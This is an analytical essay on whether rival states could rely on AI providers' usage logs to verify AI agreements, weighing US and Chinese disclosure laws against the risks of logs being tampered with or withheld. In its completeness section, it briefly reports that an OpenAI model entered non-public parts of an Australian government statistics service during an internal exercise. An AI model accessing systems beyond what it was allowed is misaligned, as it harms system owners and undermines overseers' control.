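# AI usage logs under national jurisdiction, and whether rival states could trust them

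## What AI usage logs are and what a rival state would need from them

An AI usage log is a company's record of the requests that people and programs send to an AI model it runs. Each entry lists the account that sent the request, the time, and the version of the model that answered. Some entries also include the text of the request (the prompt) and the model's response (the output). Companies keep these logs chiefly to bill customers, trace faults and catch abuse. If two rival states agreed to limit some uses of AI, the logs would also be an obvious place to look for breaches. But each company is subject to its own government, which is one of the two parties under inspection. Whether a rival could rely on the logs depends on law, engineering and, to a large extent, what the rival wants to learn.

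### How a request becomes a log entry

Suppose an engineering firm's design software uses a hosted AI model, meaning one that runs on someone else's computers and is reached over the internet. The software sends the prompt with a key, a secret string that ties the request to the firm's account. The provider, the company that runs the model and writes the log, checks the key at a gateway server, stamps the request with a time and a number, and passes it to a machine that holds a copy of the model. That machine generates the output in tokens, which are fragments of words and also the unit of billing. The gateway counts the tokens and returns the output. Automatic filters may scan the text for signs of abuse along the way.

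Nearly every one of these steps can leave a trace, so "the log" is usually several sets of records, held on several systems and kept for different lengths of time. Billing entries are small, and accountants want them for years. Prompts and outputs are bulky and sensitive, so providers commonly delete them after a set period, and some business customers negotiate terms under which the provider stores no text at all. A log without text can show that an account sent 40,000 requests in one night, but not whether they concerned tax returns or the control software of a dam. This matters because most bans that two states might plausibly want concern the purpose of a request, and if any part of the log reveals that purpose, it is the text.

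The provider's software writes every log entry on machines that the provider's administrators control, normally with no outsider watching. The provider may not be the model's developer, which can license the model to a cloud company that serves the customers and holds some or all of the records. The law that matters most for the log may then be that of the cloud company's home state, the state it must obey, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

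None of this applies to a model that customers run on their own machines. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Anyone with enough hardware can download them and run the model, and the prompts then stay on that person's machines. Any log is the customer's own, and the customer can switch it off. An agreement about provider logs therefore covers only hosted models, which is a major argument for measuring usage by other means.

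### States A and B

Suppose rival states A and B agree to ban one class of use of hosted models, such as planning break-ins to the computers that run the other side's power grid. A provider in A handles 10 million requests a month and gives B a log of them at the end of each month. A is the home state, and B is the inspecting state, which wants to check the log. In a reciprocal agreement, a provider in B would do the same for A, and the same reasoning would apply.

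Ten million requests a month is about four a second, which is modest for a large provider but far too many for a person to read. At one entry a minute, day and night, the job would take 19 years. B would have to let software sort the entries or draw a random sample. If 100 of the 10 million requests broke the ban, a random sample of 10,000 entries would have about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of including at least one of them. Software could manage a sample of 300,000 entries, 3% of the log, which would raise the chance to about 95% (1 − 0.97^100).

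Those odds hold only if B can recognize a forbidden request, which is doubtful if a careful user has split the project into harmless-looking pieces. The 100 requests must also be in the log. If someone removed them before delivery, B would find nothing even if it read every remaining entry.

### Five requirements

B's needs go well beyond a file that arrives on time, and a log can meet some of them while failing the rest.

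Authenticity is the most familiar of these properties. A log is authentic if nobody has altered its entries since the provider's software made them. If an employee of the provider changes a prompt about a substation's control network into one about a school timetable, the log is no longer authentic. An entry that was false when the software wrote it is still authentic in this sense if nobody has changed it, but it is worthless to B.

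Completeness means that no relevant use is missing. It is harder to establish than whether entries have been altered, because an altered entry is at least there to examine. The provider could leave out uses without deleting anything, by sending certain customers' requests through a separate gateway that never writes to the log B receives. Completeness also depends on what counts as a use. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, reported that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Because no customer sent a request, a log of customer traffic would presumably contain no trace of this, however honestly the company kept it. A and B would therefore have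 to include internal use in their agreement or accept a large gap in what it covers.

B also needs the log to identify the user and the model correctly. An account shows only the name someone entered and the card that paid. An intelligence service in A that wanted to break the ban would be unlikely to register under its own name, and could use a front company, a reseller or a stolen key. B might detect the 100 forbidden requests but be unable to tell whether A's government had violated the treaty or a criminal gang had sent them, and the two cases call for very different responses. Governments already depend on this kind of identification. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers that rent out computing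 power. A rule like that works only if somebody establishes who the renter is. The log could also misidentify the model, because the provider could attach the version label to a different model, or to a copy of the same model without its safety training.

Both states need the secrets in and around the logs to be protected. Prompts contain source code, medical histories, unfinished contracts and very likely the working notes of A's officials, so 10 million of them would give B extremely valuable intelligence. Without protection, A will not agree to deliveries, and B will have no logs to inspect. B also has its own secrets to guard, because if A can see which entries B's inspectors examine closely, A learns what B suspects. This requirement conflicts with correct identification and with any reading of the text, because a log that reveals less is safer to share but lets B check less.

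B needs continued access to the logs, which is easy to overlook while relations are good. The logs might arrive every month for two years and then stop during a crisis, when B most wants them. B also needs access to old entries, because it may learn only in June what it should have searched for in January, and by then the provider may have deleted January's text under its normal schedule.

### Reading a log and falsifying it

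People who argue about foreign technology companies often merge the fear that a company's home state can read its logs with the separate fear that the state can have them altered, cut or withheld.

In the example, if A's government reads the log, the provider's customers lose privacy, including any in B. B has good reason to object on their behalf, but its evidence about A's conduct is no worse, because reading the log doesn't change what it records. If A's government instead has the provider remove 100 entries, B can no longer rely on the log as evidence, even though no customer loses privacy.

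The two interact. Officials in A who can search the log can find the incriminating entries and delete only those, whereas blind deletion would be clumsy and might be noticed. But encrypting the log so that only B can read it does not stop A from ordering the provider not to send it.

Laws on compelled disclosure dominate the dispute over both American and Chinese companies, but they bear directly only on a state's ability to read the logs. An order under such a law makes a company hand over a copy of data that it holds or controls, and leaves the original unchanged. Evidence that A can compel disclosure is therefore not evidence that A can compel forgery. Likewise, a promise from A never to demand the data would give B no evidence about whether the log is complete. A state can compel withholding through a separate legal instrument, the blocking rule, which forbids a company to give data to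 a foreign government without permission. A company that wants to please its government may also act without a legal order, and B would have trouble ruling that out by studying A's statutes.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have three recent commitments on AI: a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents, and an understanding about human control of military decisions. These are much looser than the agreement between A and B, and the two countries have no public agreement like it.

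The dialogue began with President Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that by early September the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. Of the known agenda items, this is the closest to the ban in the example, and usage logs would be a natural source of evidence for such monitoring. China's commerce ministry later said that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), published around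 the same time, describes a proposed notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security and lists mistrust among the obstacles.

The leaders adopted both ideas during Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. Their governments announced an incident channel and a further exchange of views in nearly identical texts. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council as promising it "in November 2026". The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

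It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a formal meeting. On November 10 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said officials had talked at a technical level but "we don't have anything to announce on it", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes noted that the governments had still not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). As of early December, neither government seems to have published an account of a formal November session or any decision from one. The American wording would allow Washington to count the technical talks as the promised exchange.

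The incident channel rests on self-reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described it as a way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it, which incidents qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Nothing public suggests that the side receiving an alert could inspect anything, though it would want to. If a model hosted in one country was involved in an attack on the other, and the host government blamed a rogue customer, the victim would first ask for the provider's log.

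The understanding on military AI came out of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent described it to CNBC on November 20. Its scope is unclear from his remarks, as carried by AsiaOne. He speaks at one point of human involvement in "any military decisions" and at another says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would not cover minor operations. AsiaOne's report includes no method of checking either version, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the commitment would work. Provider logs would probably be of little use here even if both governments opened them. Human control depends on what an officer does after seeing the model's output, and a log entry ends with that output. Armed forces can also run models on their own machines, outside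 the provider's logs.

So no publicly known method can check any of the three. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way. A monthly usage log would be a far more ambitious exchange, and people disagree about whether it could ever be worth having.

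Skeptics of American and Chinese companies alike argue that a state should discount any record kept by a company that its rival's government can compel. Advocates of data localization, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country, would keep logs at home and out of foreign reach. Others would give the log, or a copy, to a neutral custodian that neither rival controls. Another proposal uses cryptography to expose any later change to a log, whoever holds it. Still others would measure AI use independently instead of relying on the provider's records.

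## The objection to logs held by American companies, and Washington's reply

Critics in Europe, Canada and China make much the same objection to American cloud and AI companies. They argue that an American company must obey American courts and agencies wherever its servers are, and that a court can order it to produce the data it controls. On this view, moving a log from Virginia to Frankfurt or Toronto does not put it out of Washington's reach. A Canadian government white paper on cloud computing concluded that as long as a foreign country's laws bind a provider operating in Canada, "Canada will not have full sovereignty over its data". France's SecNumCloud certification and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act rest on similar reasoning.

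Beijing bases its complaint on where data is located. Its Global Initiative on Data Security, announced in September 2020, asks states to get a country's permission before using companies to obtain data located there. American law allows investigators to obtain such data without that permission.

### From a server in Dublin to the CLOUD Act

The current law grew out of a dispute over one email account. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on government access to records held by communications and computing services, and Microsoft argued that the act gave an American judge no power to order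 a search in Ireland. The government answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States without any agent going to Ireland, and that a company must produce what it controls.

A district judge agreed with the government in 2014, but a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, before the court ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The government then obtained a new warrant under that law, and in April the Supreme Court declared the case moot.

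The act's central provision, section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose communications and customer records "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. A provider has possession or custody of data that it holds for itself or for someone else. Control, the broadest of the terms, usually means a legal right to obtain the data, though some courts also count the practical ability to do so. An American AI company whose engineers can search a log on an Irish subsidiary's servers would find it very hard to deny control. It would have a better argument if an independent European firm held the only copy and could refuse the company's request for it.

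Encryption protects AI prompts less than it protects messages. As *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out, a provider cannot hand over the readable text of end-to-end encrypted messages because it has no key. But an ordinary hosted AI model needs the readable prompt to produce an answer, so the text is on the provider's systems at least briefly. Not storing that text is the provider's most reliable protection against a later demand for it.

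Section 2713 applies to any provider within American jurisdiction, so a French or Chinese company that sells AI services to customers in the United States could receive an order for records it keeps at home. In a 2019 white paper, the Justice Department said that whether a foreign company falls under American jurisdiction depends on the facts of each case, mainly how far the company has deliberately directed its business at the United States. A customer that buys from a European provider with a New York sales office may still be exposed to American orders, though less than if it bought from an American provider.

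Congress gave providers a special but narrow way to contest an order that conflicts with foreign law. A provider has 14 days to ask the court to modify or quash the order. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a resident of the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court then weighs what EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) lists as both governments' interests, the provider's American ties, the importance of the evidence and the availability of a less damaging alternative. The provider can lose even when the laws clearly conflict.

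A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with Washington under the act. These agreements let each side's investigators send orders directly to the other side's providers instead of requesting evidence through slow diplomatic channels. The US attorney general must first certify that the partner's law adequately protects privacy and civil liberties. Britain and Australia were the first to bring such agreements into force. Canada was still negotiating when Senator Wyden's office published a 2026 letter about a Canadian surveillance bill. China has no agreement and is very unlikely to get one. If an American order conflicted with Chinese law, the provider could still ask the court to weigh China's interests under older judge-made rules, but it could not use the motion Congress created.

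### Whether prompts count as stored communications

The Stored Communications Act protects some parts of an AI usage log more than others. A prosecutor can obtain a customer's name, address, payment details and connection times with a subpoena, which needs no judge's prior approval. For other records about the customer, probably including the model version and the number of tokens, the prosecutor needs a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. The contents of communications have the most protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, investigators need a warrant for messages in electronic storage for 180 days or less. Since an appeals court ruling in 2010, large providers have generally insisted on a warrant for older messages too.

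It is less certain that prompts and outputs are "contents" in this sense. The statute covers two kinds of business: services that let users send and receive electronic communications, and services that offer the public computer storage or processing. A person who types into a chatbot is writing to the company's machine, not to another person, and some courts have held that a business does not become a communications service merely because customers write to it through its website. The second category seems to fit better. When Congress drafted the law, a report by the U.S. Senate (1986) described computer operators that processed records for a customer's benefit and often kept copies for about three months, which is also a fair description of a hosted AI model.

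But the statute protects contents held by a processing service only if the provider is not allowed to look at them for other purposes. Many AI companies reserve the right to scan prompts for abuse, and some train new models on them. A prosecutor could argue that the statute therefore does not protect these companies' logs.

If that argument succeeded, foreign critics would have more to worry about. Section 2713 applies only to providers in one of the two categories, but American courts have long enforced ordinary subpoenas for documents that a company controls abroad. A log outside the Stored Communications Act could therefore lose the act's safeguards, and a court could still order the company to produce it. In practice, investigators seem to treat prompts as contents. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on what it called the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data. Homeland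 Security agents investigating a child-exploitation site had learned from a suspect's remarks what he had typed into ChatGPT, and they used the warrant to ask OpenAI who had written those prompts.

### Foreign intelligence and secret orders

All of this concerns criminal investigations. Foreign critics worry at least as much about intelligence collection, which can proceed without suspicion of a crime.

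The best-known power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress enacted in 2008. It lets agencies choose foreigners abroad as targets and collect their communications without a separate court order for each person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. The certification describes the procedures agencies will use to choose targets and to store and search what they collect. If the court approves these procedures, the government can direct providers to assist for up to a year.

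*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies designate targets by identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. People commonly open AI accounts with an email address, so the same identifier could lead an agency to someone's prompts. AI companies very probably fall within the law, because its definition of a provider includes computer processing services, and in 2024 Congress widened the definition to cover most businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The directives are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often, if ever, an agency has used one to collect AI logs.

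Congress postponed Section 702's expiry date in April 2026 but failed to agree on a longer renewal, and the section lapsed on June 12. Collection has continued because existing directives remain in force until they expire. The court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, calculates that collection can run until March 17, 2027. Providers must still comply with the directives. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court can order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses, and the Brennan Center warns that such a company would risk heavy fines.

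Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees are pushing to renew the surveillance powers before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms. The reform these opponents most want, a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications in the collected data, would not protect a user in Paris or Shanghai.

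Even a permanent end to Section 702 would do little to reassure a rival government. The agencies would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This requirement would protect a Chinese ministry much less than an engineer in Munich, because the ministry is a foreign power by definition.

The FBI can also issue a national security letter, a written demand for basic customer records in terrorism and counterintelligence investigations. The letter needs no advance approval from a judge and can come with a ban on telling the customer, but the FBI cannot lawfully use it to obtain the text of prompts. Criminal investigators can ask a court for a similar ban if telling the customer might endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. Companies can challenge these bans, and some have succeeded. Until a ban is lifted,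 the customer or foreign government whose data is at stake may not know there is a demand to contest.

### What companies have had to hand over

Judging by the public record, criminal requests for AI data seem to have begun on a small scale. *Forbes* reported that, by OpenAI's own figures, the company received 71 government requests for user information in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information about 132 accounts, when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. Requests have probably grown with the service since then, but those figures are not evidence that the American police were reading chatbot logs in bulk.

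The figures are much less informative about national security demands. Federal law lets companies publish these totals only in broad bands, such as 0 to 249 for a half-year. A company that received no demands could publish the same band as one that received 200. A single demand can also cover many accounts.

The largest known intervention in an AI company's logs came from a civil lawsuit to which the government was not a party. The *New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new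 logs ended on September 26. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

This was alarming for anyone worried about confidentiality, because a dispute about newspaper articles had overridden a published deletion policy for users worldwide. An inspecting state might see the order more favorably, because it made the log more complete. The order also showed that a court can make a provider preserve text on a large scale and release a manageable sample, which is close to what state B would want in the two-rivals example. But it did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise service or business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store no text. A government contractor with something to hide would be more likely to use one of these arrangements than a free account.

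On June 10, 2025, a month after Wang's order, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He replied that he could not, and added that it had never happened. This is the critics' favorite piece of testimony, but they usually quote only the first half. Both halves can be true, because a company can be subject to a legal power that has never been used. Amazon's cloud business has likewise reported that it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States since it began publishing such figures in 2020. A rival can infer little from either company's assurance about a future crisis, when the incentive to use the power would be far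 stronger.

### Washington's reply

American officials say critics have mistaken an ordinary evidence law for a surveillance program. The Justice Department argued in a 2019 white paper that the CLOUD Act created no new kind of order and only confirmed that providers must produce data they control. To obtain the contents of an account, investigators must show an independent judge probable cause to believe that particular account contains evidence of a crime. They cannot use the warrant to collect every customer's data, and the act does not require companies to decrypt anything. The department says the law helps investigators with terrorism, violent crime, child exploitation and cybercrime.

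The Microsoft case supports part of this. Microsoft fought its own government for more than four years, withheld the emails throughout, and won in a federal appeals court. Washington changed the outcome by passing a public statute, which it would not have needed if it could simply tell Microsoft what to do.

Washington can also point out that its critics use similar rules. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, requires members to let their authorities order people and companies on their territory to produce data they possess or control. The EU's own e-evidence regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, lets a prosecutor or judge in one member state order a service provider active in the EU to produce data wherever it is stored. European officials can reasonably answer that their rules contain different safeguards, but they can no longer object on principle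 to orders that require a company to produce data stored abroad.

In a cable dated November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Rubio told American diplomats to raise the issue with foreign officials by December 19. Reuters reviewed the cable, which the State Department has not released. According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), Rubio gave the diplomats three main arguments: that American law provides Justice Department oversight and judicial review, that many other countries have comparable rules, and that China's laws compel companies to hand over data without due process or a right of appeal. EconoTimes quotes him as writing that the CLOUD Act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules".

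Rubio's immediate concern was commercial. He warned that foreign distrust could lead to certification schemes and public tenders that shut out American companies. International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) likewise describes the cable as an effort to protect access to government contracts. This commercial motive does not make his legal points wrong. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, grants that Washington has legitimate worries about governments that use digital sovereignty to suppress dissent. It adds that allies also see the United States as a country that lacks comprehensive privacy protections and whose diplomacy partly serves its own cloud companies.

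The reply is strong on criminal warrants, and I would not expect a fair-minded European to dismiss it. It is weaker on two other points. The claim about serious crime describes how the Justice Department uses the law, but the statutory limit to serious crime applies to orders that foreign partners send under executive agreements, so an American prosecutor can seek a warrant for a lesser offense. None of the three arguments reported from the cable addresses Section 702, under which no judge approves the individual target.

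A rival state would also give judicial review less weight than a private customer would. An independent court protects the customer against arbitrary officials, but to Beijing an American judge is part of the state under inspection and applies that state's law, often in a sealed proceeding where China has no lawyer. Even if the contrast with Chinese law is accurate, China could still have good reason to distrust a log that American agencies can read.

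### Whether any of these powers allows a false record

None of the statutes behind these orders authorizes an official to make a provider write a false usage entry or delete a true one. Several instead help preserve records. Under the Stored Communications Act, for example, investigators can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and then for 90 more, while they seek a court order. The critics have therefore shown that American law lets Washington read these logs, but not that it lets Washington have them falsified.

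The law is less clear on orders that would make a company change its software. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write a program that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the question. An order to falsify a log would go much further, because it would force the company to deceive people rather than help with a search. Still, in the Apple case the government claimed the power to direct engineering work under an old and very general statute. Senator Wyden's office recognizes the danger of another country doing this. In its letter on the Canadian bill, the office treats "technical engineering mandates" as a separate threat from demands for stored data and urges Washington to secure a ban on them in the CLOUD Act negotiations.

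American law also gives an inspecting state little protection against a company willing to falsify its logs. The main federal statute on falsified records punishes people who try to obstruct matters within the US government's jurisdiction, and it was not written for a company that misleads China with Washington's approval. A treaty could require a new law making it a crime to falsify logs meant for foreign inspectors. Without one, the inspecting state would rely largely on the provider's concern for its reputation.

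Washington can more easily keep sensitive use out of B's view by buying AI services on a separate network. In 2024, Microsoft set up a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. An agreement that covered only commercial services would miss such use, even if no one forged a log entry or broke a law.

The federal government also pressures AI companies by means other than legal orders. In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily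 blocked the government's measures.

Foreign governments noticed this kind of leverage. *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July Rubio sent diplomats talking points against the idea that Washington could remotely switch off American technology abroad. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* links the talking points to an international backlash against the administration's efforts to control AI companies' models. A rival would be more likely to have its log deliveries interrupted than to receive forged logs, since separate American rules already forbid some disclosures to foreign governments.

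The Anthropic dispute can support either side. The administration was ready to threaten a company's business to change how it runs its models, and logging is part of running them. But the company refused publicly, and a judge ruled against the government within weeks. Covert tampering would require engineers, lawyers and officials to stay silent in a country where such secrets have leaked before, as when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, exposed the agency's collection of data from American internet companies in 2013. The chance of a leak makes a large and lasting falsification risky for Washington. It is much weaker protection against the quiet removal of 100 entries from 10 million, which a handful of people could do in an afternoon.

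## The objection to logs held by Chinese companies, and the narrower reading of Chinese law

American officials and their allies argue that a Chinese company can neither refuse a request from China's security services nor tell anyone about it, a stronger claim than European critics make about the United States. If they are right, a state inspecting a Chinese provider's usage log could not count on a court fight or a leak, either of which might warn it in the American case.

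*Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 leaflet for American businesses from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists Chinese laws and describes what each one does. It says the National Intelligence Law requires both Chinese and foreign companies to give China's intelligence agencies access or work with them, and may force Chinese employees of American firms to help. A notice at the end tells readers not to rely on the leaflet for legal analysis.

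Governments have acted on the same view. In August 2018 Australia kept the Chinese telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks. It named neither company and referred only to suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", according to The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*. Extrajudicial directions are given outside the courts, so a company that receives one may have nobody to appeal to. In October 2026 the United States ordered most civilian federal agencies to remove technology made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, according to dpa-AFX's *US Bans DeepSeek AI From Civilian Government Systems Over Security Concerns* (2026). Rubio repeated the objection in his November cable, which complained of missing due process.

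### The National Intelligence Law, article by article

Most versions of the objection start from China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect on June 28, 2017. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, described it as a move from defense to offense. Earlier security laws had mostly required citizens to help protect the country against spies, while this one required them to help China's agencies gather intelligence.

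Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn. A May 2017 draft listed the bodies with this duty, including companies and political parties, but the final text uses only the word "organizations". In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish brief on the law, Carlsson (2025) interprets this change as a deliberate choice to leave nobody out.

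Article 10 lets the agencies use the "necessary methods, means and channels" at home and abroad. Article 11 directs them to look for acts that foreigners commit, direct, fund or join in and that endanger China's security and interests. Article 14 puts Article 7 into effect by allowing an agency to ask organizations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require", and translators disagree about which to use.

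Article 16 is the clause most relevant to a usage log. It lets an officer with the right approval and credentials enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or take relevant files. Article 17 also lets officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and set up their own equipment on the site if necessary. They must return what they used, pay for it and compensate for damage. Neither article gives a judge a role in these decisions.

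Article 15 has attracted less attention, but it should worry an inspecting state. It allows the agencies, after strict approval procedures, to use "identity protection measures", which presumably include cover identities. A Chinese intelligence officer could then lawfully appear in a provider's log as an ordinary customer. The entry would be authentic and complete but would misidentify the user.

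The penalties written into the law are modest. Under Article 28, the agency can recommend that an employer dismiss someone who obstructs lawful intelligence work, and the police or state security can issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. Prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct amounts to a crime. Article 29 provides similar penalties for leaking intelligence secrets, so an employee who told a foreign customer about a request would risk detention or prosecution.

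Several clauses support a narrower reading of the law. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect human rights and the legitimate interests of organizations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and Article 31 makes them liable to punishment if they do. Article 27 lets anyone report an abuse to "the relevant authorities" and forbids retaliation, but the law has no procedure by which a company could ask a court to cancel a request before it complies.

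### The laws on data, networks and espionage

Article 35 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, more closely resembles American compelled disclosure. When the police or state security need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, they must complete "strict approval procedures", and the company must cooperate. The article doesn't specify who gives the approval. Regulators can fine a company that refuses up to 500,000 yuan, or about $74,000. Article 36 restricts disclosure to foreign courts and police.

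The Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025 with effect from January 1, 2026, contains a similar duty. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research center, Article 30 requires network operators to give the police and state security "technical support and assistance" in lawful work on national security and crime. "Network operators" covers anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which includes a company that hosts an AI model. A machine translation hosted by NIAID, an American medical research institute, includes the matching penalty clause, which lets regulators order a company to comply if it refuses and fine it if it persists. The American leaflet goes further and describes the law as requiring data stored in China to be accessible to the intelligence services. The text requires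 companies to help on request, but it does not require a standing connection to every company's records.

Other parts of the Cybersecurity Law would help an inspecting state. Article 23 requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, which means the state could search January's entries in June. Article 26 requires real identity information from users of internet access, messaging and publishing services, so ordinary customers could be easier to identify from some Chinese records than from American ones. Article 44 forbids operators from tampering with or damaging the personal information they collect.

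Each of these rules has a gap. The logs in Article 23 record a network's operation and security incidents, and the article does not require providers to keep the text of prompts. China's 2023 rules on generative AI expressly mention users' inputs and usage records, but they forbid providers from illegally retaining any that identify the user. The Central Military Commission regulates military networks separately, so the civilian rules would be no guide to military use, which an inspecting state might fear most.

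A revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on July 1, 2023. State security officers can examine and collect relevant data if the head of a city-level or higher office of their own agency approves, and people they ask for evidence of espionage may not refuse. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence notes that the law also expanded the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to cover any documents, data or materials related to national security, a phrase the law does not define.

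This wider definition could do more damage to an inspection agreement than the duty to hand over data. If an engineer at a Chinese provider noticed that 100 entries had disappeared and told the foreign inspectors, a prosecutor could call that passing national security data to a foreign government. Carlsson reports that the authorities have detained several foreign professionals since the law took effect, and argues that the secrecy rules discourage companies from inquiring thoroughly even for ordinary business reasons. A treaty could protect people who report missing entries, but the engineer would have to believe the protection would hold.

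### The case for reading the law narrowly

Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School who founded the website China Law Translate, argues that foreign commentators read far more into Article 7 than it says. He considers the statute poor evidence that Chinese companies face official pressure, but he does not conclude that they are safe from it.

Lawyers who read the law narrowly begin with the phrase "in accordance with the law" in Article 7. That article is one of the general provisions, where Chinese statutes usually set out principles, and the phrase implies that a more specific rule must define what a company has to do. Article 14 covers only "necessary" help. Article 11 ties the agencies' work to foreign threats, so it is hard to read as a power to collect every customer's prompts. Article 28 punishes obstruction, which arguably does not include simply declining to help.

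That last argument offers little protection for a usage log, because the data and cybersecurity laws both penalize refusal. The narrower reading is much more convincing as a reply to the claim that an agency could order a company to sabotage its own product or falsify its records. None of these laws mentions such a power, and Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law is hard to reconcile with it.

Huawei made this kind of argument in 2018 and 2019. It commissioned an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, sets out the opinion's main claims and other lawyers' responses. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law authorizes officials to demand a backdoor (a hidden way into equipment), and that the law protects companies' legitimate interests.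 It also argued that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries are outside the intelligence law's territorial reach, and that officials may demand help with counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals. Jacques deLisle, an American law professor, submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei, according to the blog post *Huawei* (2019).

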